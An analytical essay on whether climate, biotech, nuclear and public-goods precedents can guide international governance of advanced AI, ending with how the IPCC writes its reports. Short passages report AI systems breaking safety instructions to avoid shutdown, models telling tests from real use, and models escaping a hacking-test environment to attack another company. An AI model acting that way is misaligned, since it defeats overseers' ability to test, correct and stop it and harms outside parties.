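# What climate change, genetic modification and antibiotic resistance can teach about governing advanced AI

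## What makes a risk collective

A collective risk is a possible harm to many people that depends on the combined conduct of many actors, or that one actor can impose on everyone. Climate change is of the first kind, since no single country's emissions would cause it. The escape of a dangerous microbe is of the second, since one careless laboratory could release it. Governments have spent decades building institutions for such risks, including the climate treaties, the rules on genetically modified organisms and the programs against antibiotic resistance. Many researchers and officials now look to these institutions for guidance on advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems and the more capable ones expected to follow them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that coalitions are usually better placed than single companies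 or countries to deal with AI's risks. Whether the older institutions offer much guidance depends on what sort of collective risk AI is. Economists developed most of the vocabulary for that question long before anyone applied it to AI.

### Advanced AI and the harms people fear from it

General-purpose AI systems learn patterns from very large amounts of text, images and other data, and can then do many kinds of work, such as writing, programming and answering scientific questions. Engineers do not write the rules by hand; a training process adjusts the strength of the connections in a network of simple processing units until the results improve. Newer systems also work as agents that plan and act toward a goal with little human supervision, using tools such as a web browser. Few organizations can build the leading systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,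 2026) puts the cost of developing one from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) is the first product of a scientific body that the General Assembly set up in 2025. It counts 59 notable models from institutions in the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world. Private firms produced 91% of them. Many decisions about safeguards and release therefore rest with frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable systems, while more than a billion people use conversational AI every week.

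One feared harm is misuse. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The United Nations panel describes a model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The same skill can be used to repair such flaws or to exploit them. AI can also cause accidents, because systems invent facts and write faulty code, and people have less chance to step in before an agent's mistake does damage. A third fear is that AI systems will operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this. The UN panel, reporting in July 2026, found that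 reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems did not exist, and cited laboratory tests in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid shutdown. The last fear is gradual social damage that leaves the public less able to tell true from false, workers less secure, and people's judgment weakened by reliance on AI.

### Costs that fall on others and goods that nobody can fence off

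An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who did not choose it. A coal-fired power station sells electricity to its customers, but the warming it causes also harms people who never bought any. The price of the electricity leaves out that harm, so the station burns more coal than it would if its owners had to pay for the damage. Externalities can also be beneficial. *Multi-country collaboration in responding to global infectious disease threats* (Jit, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of vaccination in one country, which may prevent the emergence of variants that would cause disease elsewhere. A government can tax, subsidize or regulate an externality within its own territory, but when the people affected live in other countries, correcting it takes coordination between governments.

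Economists classify goods by whether anyone can exclude others from using them and whether one person's use leaves less for others. Most of the examples below come from *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues.

| | Each use leaves less for others | Use leaves as much as before |
|---|---|---|
| **Owners can shut others out** | Private good: an oil reserve | Club good: a satellite network |
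| **Nobody can shut others out** | Common-pool resource: ocean fish stocks, the effectiveness of an antibiotic | Public good: a stable climate, the eradication of a disease |

A public good is a benefit that nobody can be shut out of and that one person's use does not reduce. A common-pool resource is also open to all, but each use depletes it. Antibiotics are a common-pool resource because each course of treatment kills the susceptible bacteria and can leave resistant ones to multiply, which makes the drug a little less useful to later patients. The patient receives the whole benefit of the treatment but bears only a tiny part of the loss. Sekeris (2015), in *Tragedy of the Climate Commons*, describes the same imbalance for the climate. The climate fits both definitions, because nobody uses up a stable climate by enjoying it, but every ton of carbon dioxide emitted uses up some of the atmosphere's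 limited room for more.

Some goods become public only if their holders share them. Knowledge is the main example, because using it does not exhaust it, but whoever has it can keep it secret. A frontier developer that discovers a better way to test its models can publish the method or withhold it. Blomquist and colleagues see a particular obstacle to publishing, because safety work often makes AI more capable too. Tools for examining a model's internals may improve oversight but also help their owner build a stronger system, so a government that regards AI as a strategic asset will hesitate to share them with a rival.

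Free-riding means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it. A company that invests in AI safety pays for it alone, but everyone is protected, including its competitors. Each company therefore has a reason to spend less than would be best for the group. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of papers on AI safety and AI ethics, found broad agreement among the papers that discuss races between developers that competition undermines precautions, but disagreement about whether anyone can make cooperation credible and enforceable. Within a country, the standard solution to free-riding is compulsory taxation, which is how governments fund national defense. But *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a commentary in Resources written after the Bali climate conference, points out that no world government exists to levy such a tax for a stable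 climate.

The term "public good" is easily overused. Smith and MacKellar (2007), in *Global public goods and the global health agenda*, complained that advocates risked applying it to almost anything that promotes development. Jonathan Anomaly (2009), reviewing *Why Cooperate?*, a book on global public goods by the economist Scott Barrett, objected when Barrett applied it to a ban on human genetic enhancement. In Anomaly's view, the idea works for outcomes that everyone can recognize as beneficial whatever their moral commitments, and many people do not want such a ban. The same objection applies to AI. Almost everyone benefits if no AI system causes a catastrophe, but a rule that slows AI development or decides what a chatbot may tell its users leaves some people better off and others worse off, and calling it a public good does not settle the dispute between them.

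### How separate efforts add up

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules matter in practice. If three countries make efforts *a*, *b* and *c*, the protection they all enjoy may be

- the sum, *a* + *b* + *c*, as with cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, where a ton saved anywhere counts the same;
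- the weakest effort, min(*a*, *b*, *c*), as with containing a dangerous organism, where the worst-run laboratory decides whether it gets out;
- the best single effort, max(*a*, *b*, *c*), as with finding a cure, which one team can discover and the rest of the world can then use.

If the three countries spend 12 units in total, the protection they get depends on how they divide the spending and which rule applies.

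| Spending by A, B and C | Sum of efforts | Weakest effort | Best single effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 10, 1, 1 | 12 | 1 | 10 |
| 12, 0, 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

For emissions, the division makes no difference. For containment, an equal split is best, and the most lopsided one gives no protection. For the cure, the most concentrated split is best. If country A, in the middle row, finds 4 more units and spends them at home, containment stays at 1. If it instead gives 2 each to B and C, containment rises to 3 and A is safer. Smallpox eradication worked this way. Rich countries gained from it because they could stop using a costly and sometimes dangerous vaccine, but they could not achieve it by acting only at home. The last case of endemic smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and eradication depended on isolating that patient and vaccinating the people around him.

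The rules also change who has a reason to pay. Suppose a unit of effort costs 1 and a unit of protection is worth 0.5 to each of the three countries. Under the sum rule, a country that spends 1 gets 0.5 back, while the three together gain 1.5. Each does better by waiting for the others, so nobody pays. Under the weakest-link rule, if the countries start from equal efforts, all three must spend 1 more to gain another unit of protection. Each would get back only 0.5, so the spending is not worthwhile for any country or for the group. If the protection were worth 2 to each country, it would be worthwhile for both. Each country's interest matches the group's, but the countries still have to trust one another, because a country wastes its money if either of the others holds back.

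When protection depends on the best single effort, whether a country acts depends largely on how much it stands to gain. Resources gives the example of an asteroid on course to hit the Earth and argues that one country would pay to deflect it even if no other helped, since its own survival would be worth more than the cost. Where the benefit to any one country is smaller, each may wait for another to act. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the most free-riding under the best-effort rule and the least under the weakest-link rule, as theory predicted.

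Different parts of AI safety fall under different rules. Blomquist and colleagues place common standards for safety testing under the sum, because such standards need broad participation and developers might otherwise move to countries with laxer requirements. Preventing unsafe development is a weakest-link problem, since unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. A breakthrough in proving mathematically that a system behaves as intended would depend on the best single effort. Few companies can currently build the most capable systems, which ought to make agreement easier. But some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can then run the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Each such release of a dangerous model would therefore put it in the hands of people whom no agreement among a handful of companies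 could bind.

### Diffuse harms and sudden ones

Diffuse harms build up from many small acts, none of them decisive. Climate change and antibiotic resistance are mostly of this kind, and so are AI's effects on jobs and public trust. The damage happens over years and can be tracked in statistics. The United Nations panel cites a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but also Danish data that show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. Governments can use such figures to compare policies and change course.

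Sudden harms arrive in a single event, and may come from a single actor and leave no chance to correct the mistake. Examples include an engineered pathogen, an AI-assisted attack that brings down a power grid, and an AI system that escapes human control. Because the first failure may be the catastrophe, a record without incidents is weak evidence of safety. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The dilemma is sharpest for sudden harms. Testing in advance should help, but models have become better at distinguishing a test from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous capability.

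Partial cooperation is therefore more useful when harm accumulates from many sources than when a single actor can cause a catastrophe. A treaty that covers four-fifths of the world's emissions can achieve much of what a universal treaty would. An agreement that covers four-fifths of the laboratories able to make a lethal organism may achieve little if the remaining fifth are the careless ones. Most precedents from climate policy concern harm that accumulates slowly, so people who cite them for a sudden AI catastrophe need a further argument that they apply.

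Gradual and abrupt risks are not always distinct. A warming climate may cross a threshold, a level at which a gradual danger turns into an abrupt and much larger loss. The same could happen with AI. If hospitals, banks and power companies come to depend on agents built from the same few models, years of uneventful adoption could end in one failure that hits them all at once.

### What a regime does

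A regime is the set of treaties, bodies, rules and habits that states use to manage one international problem. It rarely has a single headquarters. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) uses the term "regime complex" for a group of institutions that address the same issue.

A regime can perform five tasks. It can assess the science, as the UN panel now does for AI by recording what researchers agree and disagree about without prescribing policy. It can set limits, such as a cap on emissions or a ban on a class of weapons. It can also check compliance, though otherwise similar regimes differ widely in how much they do this. By Rhodes and Kemp's count, the organization that inspects members of the chemical weapons treaty has around 500 staff and an annual budget of about €70 million. The biological weapons treaty had a support unit of three people and no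 means of verification, because negotiations to create a verification system failed in the early 2000s.

The fourth task is to compensate participants, and a regime that neglects it can lose the cooperation it already has. Jit and colleagues recount how Indonesia gave the World Health Organization genetic data on avian influenza. The organization passed the data to a pharmaceutical company, which used them to make a vaccine and sold it to Indonesia. Indonesia then stopped sharing data. Access to the vaccine would have been enough compensation, even without cash.

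The fifth task is to restrict trade or research, because the activity is dangerous or to put pressure on countries that stay outside an agreement. Anomaly, following Barrett, credits the trade sanctions in the ozone treaty with removing most of the advantage of free-riding. He contrasts them with the Kyoto Protocol on climate, which bound only the wealthiest countries and left more than 150 others free to ride on their efforts.

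## The argument that AI is a shared global risk

People who want international institutions for advanced AI usually argue in five steps. Most steps rely on a comparison with an older risk, and different comparisons support different steps.

| Step | Comparison that proponents offer |
|---|---|
| 1. The harm crosses borders | Climate change and pandemics, since emissions and infections spread whatever the neighboring countries do |
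| 2. No state or company can prevent it alone | Climate change, since no country's cuts are enough by themselves |
| 3. Competition discourages restraint | The nuclear arms race, and the conduct of fossil fuel companies |
| 4. Other risks of this shape got international institutions | The bodies that assess climate science, inspect nuclear sites and track epidemics |
| 5. AI should have them too | None, since this is the conclusion |

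Steps 1 to 3 are claims about AI that evidence can support or undermine. Step 5 follows only if the institutions in step 4 worked for reasons that also apply to AI.

### The steps one by one

The World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, published a study that makes nearly the whole argument, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the study with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. They argue that AI is hard to constrain with national rules, yet no country can escape its effects. As evidence they cite a worldwide count of AI incidents, which rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024, and a European Union tally of 11,079 cyber incidents in the year to June 2024.

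These figures are weak evidence for step 1. The incident count comes from a monitor that gathers news reports, so it rises with press attention. Many of the failures it counts harmed people in only one country. About 3% of the European incidents (322) affected more than one member state. An attack on a single country can still come from abroad, but many cyberattacks involve no AI. How the technology spreads is better evidence. A company can offer a model to users in most of the world at once, and anyone anywhere can copy published weights.

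Step 2 has an exception. A great power could impose safety standards on its own developers for its own protection, and people elsewhere would benefit, as they would from the country that deflects an asteroid alone. Blomquist and colleagues raise this possibility, but they warn that great powers that decide separately may also speed up the race between them, which is the problem in step 3.

Step 4 appeals partly to consistency. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites many researchers who complain that advanced AI escapes the oversight that other high-risk sectors face, although experts widely regard it as high-risk. This supports more oversight, but most oversight of aviation, food and nuclear power is national. Blomquist and colleagues point out that safety rules in all three sectors began as domestic rules and then spread internationally. The 1979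 accident at the Three Mile Island power station led first to US reforms and only later contributed to international standards. A reader could therefore accept steps 1 to 4 and still think that governments should start with domestic law.

The World Internet Conference draws lessons for AI governance from existing international bodies. It would borrow ways to check compliance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Its model for assessing risk under uncertainty is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. It would also borrow a way to settle disputes from the World Trade Organization, and a system for reporting outbreaks and tracing their source from the World Health Organization. These lessons are based on what the bodies were set up to do, but the trade organization's appeals body lost its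 quorum in December 2019, after the United States had blocked new appointments. A proponent who cites it has to explain why an AI tribunal would fare better.

### What prominent advocates compared AI with

Geoffrey Hinton's research on neural networks underlies today's AI systems. In May 2023, soon after he left Google, he said that AI "might end up being more urgent" than climate change. *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023) collects his remarks from several interviews. Hinton called climate change a huge risk too, but thought the remedy was clear, which was to "just stop burning carbon." For AI, he said, "it's not at all clear what you should do." He considered a pause in development unrealistic, and said that China would not stop if the United States did. Hinton therefore endorsed the first three steps but made the fifth harder, because governments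 cannot divide up the work of a remedy that nobody has found, though they could fund the search for one. He wanted developers to continue but to put comparable resources into safety.

Later that month Hinton signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, along with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and hundreds of others. It called for making the risk of extinction from AI a "global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war." The statement doesn't mention climate change, although its signatories include the climate writer Bill McKibben and the climate scientist Alan Robock. Pandemics and nuclear wars can kill very large numbers of people quickly, so they resemble the feared AI catastrophe more closely than slow warming does.

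The sentence sets a priority but proposes no institution. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, added steps 4 and 5 in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), where he argued that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI needed the same level of effort. "Successfully" is generous, because although nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, nine states now have them.

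Hassabis made the climate comparison that October, shortly before the first international summit on AI safety. In a Guardian interview reproduced in Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*, he said the world should treat AI as seriously as climate change and avoid repeating the delay. He used climate change mainly as an example of failure, saying "It took the international community too long to coordinate an effective global response." But he thought the IPCC was worth copying, and proposed that governments start with a similar scientific panel for AI. They would later add an international laboratory for AI safety research modeled on CERN, the European physics center, and perhaps one day create an equivalent of the IAEA to audit AI systems. He also said that none of these analogies was "directly applicable".

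Seth Baum and three co-authors had already examined several precedents in a 2022 paper. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of it, *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks*, covers biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids. Biotechnology offers examples of disputes over risky but useful research, and the first atomic bomb projects show what a race can look like. In the case of global warming, powerful companies have played down a danger they profit from. The asteroid case is encouraging because officials came to take seriously a risk that people had once laughed at.

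Baum and his co-authors concluded that even an extremely severe risk may not move anyone to act, and that success often depends on winning over the people who stand to lose from the remedy. Both findings challenge the five-step argument, which treats the severity and shape of the risk as the main reason to expect institutions. If the findings are right, an advocate who has proved that AI could be catastrophic still has to win over frontier developers, their investors and the governments that host them.

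In an Oxford paper published in March 2025, Blomquist and colleagues consider what kind of good AI safety is, instead of looking for a single precedent. The paper's sixteen authors include researchers from Britain, China and the United States. They think calling AI safety a global public good helps to justify public funding and draws attention to how other public goods are funded. But they also worry that if everyone shares the responsibility, nobody in particular may have to meet it, when a few companies and states make most of the important decisions. Countries that mainly use AI built elsewhere are also concerned that safety rules written by the leaders in AI will slow their own development.

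The paper also records disagreement about what the public good is. A group of Chinese and Western scientists who met in Venice in 2024 said it was safety methods and verification. The Manhattan Declaration, signed by Yoshua Bengio, Alondra Nelson and other experts, named scientific understanding of AI. A Chinese working report named the capacity to govern, and a United Nations advisory body also included the means to develop AI. These choices lead to different institutions, so two governments can both endorse AI safety as a global public good and still disagree about which institutions to build. An inspectorate would supply verification, a scientific panel would supply understanding, and poorer countries that want capacity would ask for funds and training.

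### The comparison in the autumn of 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over AI safety, and weeks of public argument followed. *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) describes the main elements of that argument, including Amodei's call to "pace the frontier" and a paper by Alan Chan, Hinton, Bengio and others, which predicts that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028 and then improve very rapidly. Climate change soon became a standard comparison for AI. By October The Star's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026) was presenting both as frightening human-made dangers, with AI now at the forefront of global discussion.

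Much of the argument was about whether AI or climate change deserved more attention. Hopkins (2026), in *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won't*, a political newsletter, thought people usually argued about the size of the two dangers when the real difference was time. He called climate change a failure of will and AI a failure of knowledge, and argued that public pressure works only on the first. Hinton had said something similar about the two problems three years earlier. Prideaux (2026), in *THE CATASTROPHE WE PREFER TO IMAGINE*, complained that people were captivated by an imagined AI apocalypse while a real climate catastrophe was destroying homes and ecosystems. She described acquaintances gathered round a phone, excited by a meme about AI having a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade, after floods in Nepal had dropped out of the headlines.

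Neither writer's case depends on AI and climate change having the same structure, but *Is AI digital coal?* (Steffen, 2026) argued that they do. Alex Steffen, who writes about adapting to climate change, saw in both crises a hidden escalation of risk, political efforts to deny it, and then a sudden recognition of how far it had gone. He also noted that, unlike oil companies, some people in AI have a commercial interest in talking up the worst outcomes, because danger makes their products seem powerful. He asked readers to imagine Exxon boasting in 1972 that its oil would melt the ice caps. Baum and his co-authors had raised the opposite possibility, that AI companies might play down the danger as oil companies did. A company can do both, by emphasizing the risks of future systems and minimizing those of its current products, so its statements are poor evidence of how large the risk is.

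In *The End of Nature* (1989), McKibben mourned that a warming climate had left no place on Earth independent of human influence. In *A human environmentalism*, McKibben (2026) felt a similar loss in AI, which he thought takes away the limits and struggles that give human work its meaning. He still called the greenhouse effect by far the biggest threat the world has faced, but he took the extinction warnings seriously enough to want to shut AI down as far as that is still possible. His sense of loss offers no guidance about treaties, since the loss would occur even if AI were perfectly safe.

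Hattiangadi and colleagues, a group of philosophers and computer scientists, called the expectation of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) baseless and the chance of an AI apocalypse minuscule. They feared instead that the AI race would damage the climate. They expected AI to account for 3% of global energy consumption by 2030, with fossil fuels meeting most of the additional demand. At that share, AI would add to warming without being one of its main causes, and governments already have the tools to limit ordinary externalities like this one.

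Their dismissal of the larger risk is less convincing. They argue that progress could stall in any of several areas, such as chips, data or the basic science of thinking, and that nobody can give a precise plan for reaching general intelligence. This makes the forecasts uncertain, as they say themselves, but it doesn't show that the probability is tiny, because an event can still be likely when nobody can predict its date. Developers have also trained many abilities into today's systems without first understanding how those abilities would work.

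One of their examples supports the other side. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking a hacking test broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hattiangadi and colleagues object to reports that the models had "gone rogue", because they think language models have no intentions. They hold OpenAI fully responsible because it had removed many safeguards and left the models running for weeks with too little supervision. On their account, one company's carelessness harmed another that had no say in the test. Step 1 requires only that such harm can reach outsiders, whether or not the software intended it.

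### What an analogy can do

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, the most common comparison. Hatz found three uses of the analogy that do not require the two technologies to be much alike.

An analogy can supply concepts, such as mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Hendrycks and co-authors adapted the idea to AI, suggesting that states might be deterred from seeking dominance through superhuman AI if rivals could sabotage their data centers. Stafford and colleagues combined models of arms races with models of patent races and found that spending on safety can raise the overall risk if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. Whether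 this happens in practice depends on how developers behave, which modelers have to assume.

In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that no rival will accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Toby Ord draws a warning from the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. Soviet spies obtained its key ideas despite heavy security. An AI developer that relies on secrecy to protect its lead, and plans to leave safety research until the last moment, may therefore have lost the lead by then.

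Hatz's work is still useful for widening the range of options that people will discuss. The physicist Niels Bohr personally urged Churchill and Roosevelt to support international control of atomic energy, and for a few years after the war officials debated plans that would have seemed naive before it. That history makes proposals for international control of the chips that train AI look less eccentric. But the postwar plans failed, so the precedent shows that leaders will consider giving up a great deal of sovereignty, but not whether they will ever do it.

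Critics of the nuclear comparison object that the technologies are too different. AI has uses throughout the economy, software is hard to detect, private companies lead its development, and experts disagree about the danger. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that they often make the comparison informative. For example, working out why nuclear inspection would fail for software led several of the scholars she reviews to propose monitoring chips instead, because chips are physical objects and few companies make the advanced ones.

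Her reply defends the analogy as a way of thinking but doesn't strengthen step 5. To show that an institution will transfer, someone would have to know which conditions made it work and then find the same conditions in AI. Hatz's sources explain why history rarely allows this. Nobody can rerun the Cold War without the IAEA to see what difference it made. There was only one nuclear age, so any of its features might explain a given outcome. The surviving record may also be biased. Hatz selected works that derive recommendations from a nuclear case, so their number reflects interest in the comparison and doesn't test whether the recommendations are sound.

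The nuclear record suggests that the nature of a risk does not determine whether states will agree to govern it. The Baruch Plan failed in 1946, but in 1968 states concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. The weapons had become more destructive in the meantime, but they posed the same kind of problem. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. If they are right, the nuclear case was decided by what the leading powers believed they would gain, and an argument for an AI institution based only on the features of AI leaves this out.

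### Objections to arguing from precedent

Anyone can pick the precedent that suits their conclusion. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, Mueller (2026) places the fear of AI in a tradition of alarms that proved false, and reaches the opposite view from Hendrycks. After the First World War, a British prime minister predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilization, largely because of chemical weapons, but the combatants hardly used them in the Second World War. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably towards a third world war."

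His examples show that eminent people have been confident and wrong about catastrophe, but the examples are selective. Only survivors can compile a list of predicted extinctions, so every prediction on it will have failed. Some predictions may also fail because people heed them. For example, states banned the use of chemical weapons in 1925, although fear of retaliation may have mattered more than the ban. The objection applies to Mueller's precedents as much as to anyone else's. The practical answer is to compare several cases, including failures, and to say beforehand which features make a case relevant. Baum and his co-authors partly did this by choosing four very different risks.

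A second objection is that governments compete over what counts as the risk. *AI's greatest risk* (2025), published in the Inquirer and written by an associate professor at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, argues that nuclear weapons have a measurable blast and climate change has measurable indicators, but nobody can prove to everyone whether the worst danger from AI is unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by machines. States can therefore promote the definition that favors them. In the professor's account, the American emphasis on existential risk from frontier models makes American companies indispensable partners in controlling it, Europe's emphasis on ethics extends its strength in regulation, and China's description of AI safety as a global public good challenges Western dominance. The World Internet Conference study fits this account, since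 alongside its safety proposals it criticizes export controls on technology as "zero-sum" thinking and calls for a system centered on the United Nations.

However, a definition can be correct even if it serves someone's interest, and scientists do not always follow their governments' positions. Zeng Yi, who led the conference's study, had signed the 2023 extinction statement, as had Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. Zhang also attended the scientists' meeting in Venice, which Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares to the 1955 appeal by Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell for scientists of East and West to warn jointly against nuclear war. The Tsinghua professor still favors cooperation too, but proposes that countries try out different systems of governance instead of negotiating one definition and one comprehensive agreement. That would suit problems such as discrimination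 or job losses, where a country can learn from its neighbor's mistakes, but not a sudden catastrophe, because one country's failed experiment would harm others too.

Comparing AI to climate change may also draw it into climate politics. Baum and his co-authors found that people's incentives and cultural outlook shape how they perceive a global risk, perhaps most strongly when its size is uncertain, as it is with AI. Someone who distrusts climate policy may therefore reject an "IPCC for AI" before considering what it would do. There are signs that the dispute over climate policy has reached AI. *Much of the AI-will-kill-us-all scare* (2026), an October guest post on the climate-sceptic website Watts Up With That?, attacked the funding of campaigns for global AI governance as "crazy". In December another post there, *Why Do Governments Hype the Risk of Climate Change* (2026), accused governments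 of exaggerating climate change and dismissing the risk of AI, in both cases out of national interest. The two posts take different views of AI, so hostility to climate policy does not reliably predict a position on it.

Advocates can avoid some of this by choosing another comparison, as the extinction statement did, though pandemic policy has also divided the public since COVID-19. But a different comparison would not remove the underlying conflict. Much of the resistance to climate policy came from companies and workers whose income depended on fossil fuels. Developers, chipmakers and governments that see AI as a source of power would lose from limits on advanced AI, so they would have reason to resist those limits whichever comparison advocates chose.

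## The climate science panel and its AI counterparts

Of the many institutions that advocates want to copy for AI, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the one that governments have already copied, twice. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme created it in 1988. It is a scientific assessment panel, which means that it reviews existing research for governments and does not make policy. It has no laboratories and cannot limit anyone's emissions. Governments can join such a panel without giving up any freedom to act, so it is much easier to copy than an inspectorate.

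### How the climate panel writes a report

Governments both start and finish the process of producing an IPCC report. The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* explains that experts first meet to draft an outline, and member governments agree on the scope, schedule and budget and decide whether to go ahead. Governments and observer organizations then nominate authors, and the panel's bureau, a committee of senior scientists, chooses among them. The authors work without pay. More than 830 lead authors and review editors worked on the fifth assessment, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC*. They divide into three working groups, one on the physical science, one on the effects of warming and ways to adapt to it, and one on ways to cut emissions.

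The authors base the report on published studies and do no new experiments for it. They write a first draft, which any scientist with relevant expertise can register to criticize. They then revise it and add a short summary for policymakers, and both experts and governments comment. In a final round, governments comment on the summary alone. In a fact sheet on the review, the IPCC (2024) counts 206,478 comments on the sixth assessment, including about 14,000 from that final round. The authors must answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing. The IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and answers along with the final report, so a critic who suspects that the authors ignored an inconvenient study can look up what they said about it.

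Governments accept the whole long report as a balanced account of the subject, without debating its wording, but they approve the summary line by line with the authors in the room (IPCC, 2024). A lead author of the special report on climate change and land, writing in ECO Magazine, called this stage grueling. The 195 member governments had five days, and a reserve day, to agree on every word of about 40 pages. Each line needs a consensus of the governments present, and the authors can veto text they consider inaccurate, according to Live Science.

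The veto keeps false statements out of the summary, but governments can still block true ones. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that at the session on the latest synthesis report, Finland wanted the summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected, and the line did not appear. Unanimous approval is still valuable to governments, because none of them can easily dismiss an approved sentence later as the opinion of activists.

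A full IPCC assessment cycle takes years. The first five assessments came out in 1990, 1996, 2001, 2007 and 2013, and the sixth ended with a synthesis report in 2023. The IPCC fills some of the gaps between assessments with special reports on single topics, such as the 2018 report on limiting warming to 1.5°C.

### A fixed vocabulary for uncertainty

Words such as "likely" mean different things to different readers, so the IPCC defines them with numbers. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) wrote the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* so that authors in all three working groups would treat uncertainty the same way. The website GreenFacts reproduces the main terms from the assessment that followed.

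| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors rate their confidence in a finding on a separate scale, from "very low" to "very high". The rating rises with the quality of the evidence and the level of agreement among experts. Confidence in an estimate is different from the probability it gives. For example, a weather forecaster can have high confidence that the chance of rain is 50%. A committee may also estimate that a disaster is very unlikely but have low confidence in that estimate.

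The terms also let readers see what a summary leaves out. The sixth assessment found that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would "likely" warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C in the long run. By the panel's definition, "likely" allows up to a one-in-three chance that the true figure lies outside that range. A reader who treats 4°C as the worst case therefore overlooks the warmer outcomes, which would do the most damage.

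### A shared account and a gap in action

For *A Model at its Limits*, Bremer and Wagner (2025) interviewed nine scientists who had contributed to IPCC reports, some to all six assessments. They describe a success that people now take for granted. In the late 1980s, a reasonable person could doubt that the planet was warming, that human activity was the cause, or that the problem needed urgent action. The 1990 assessment helped bring about the UN climate convention of 1992, and by the fifth assessment the evidence left little room for denial. Bremer and Wagner think the IPCC's greater achievement may be reaching agreement with governments on the state of the science.

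The carbon budget shows how a panel can influence policy without prescribing it. Because carbon dioxide accumulates in the air, the warming it causes depends on the total ever emitted. Once governments make the political choice of a temperature limit, scientists can subtract past emissions to calculate how much more can be emitted. The sixth assessment estimated that, from the start of 2020, the world could emit about 500 billion more tons and have an even chance of staying within 1.5°C. At the rate of roughly 40 billion tons a year at the time, that budget would last about twelve years.

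Emissions still kept rising. Bremer and Wagner describe a growing "knowledge–action gap", which has led some researchers to call for an end to the IPCC's work. Several of their interviewees were tired of doing so much unpaid work for so little effect. The rule that reports must be "policy-relevant" but not "policy-prescriptive" had protected the panel's authority, but some now found it frustrating because they thought the findings made clear what governments should do. The interviewees were mostly Europeans, and more than half came from the physical science group, so the study is better evidence of how senior insiders feel than of what the IPCC has changed.

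Blaming the panel for the gap would be unfair, because even when the science is certain, each country still has an incentive to free-ride on other countries' cuts. An assessment can remove ignorance and make some excuses harder to use, but it does not lower the cost of cutting emissions. Governments have reason to hope for more from an AI panel only if ignorance is a larger part of the problem with AI than it is with climate change.

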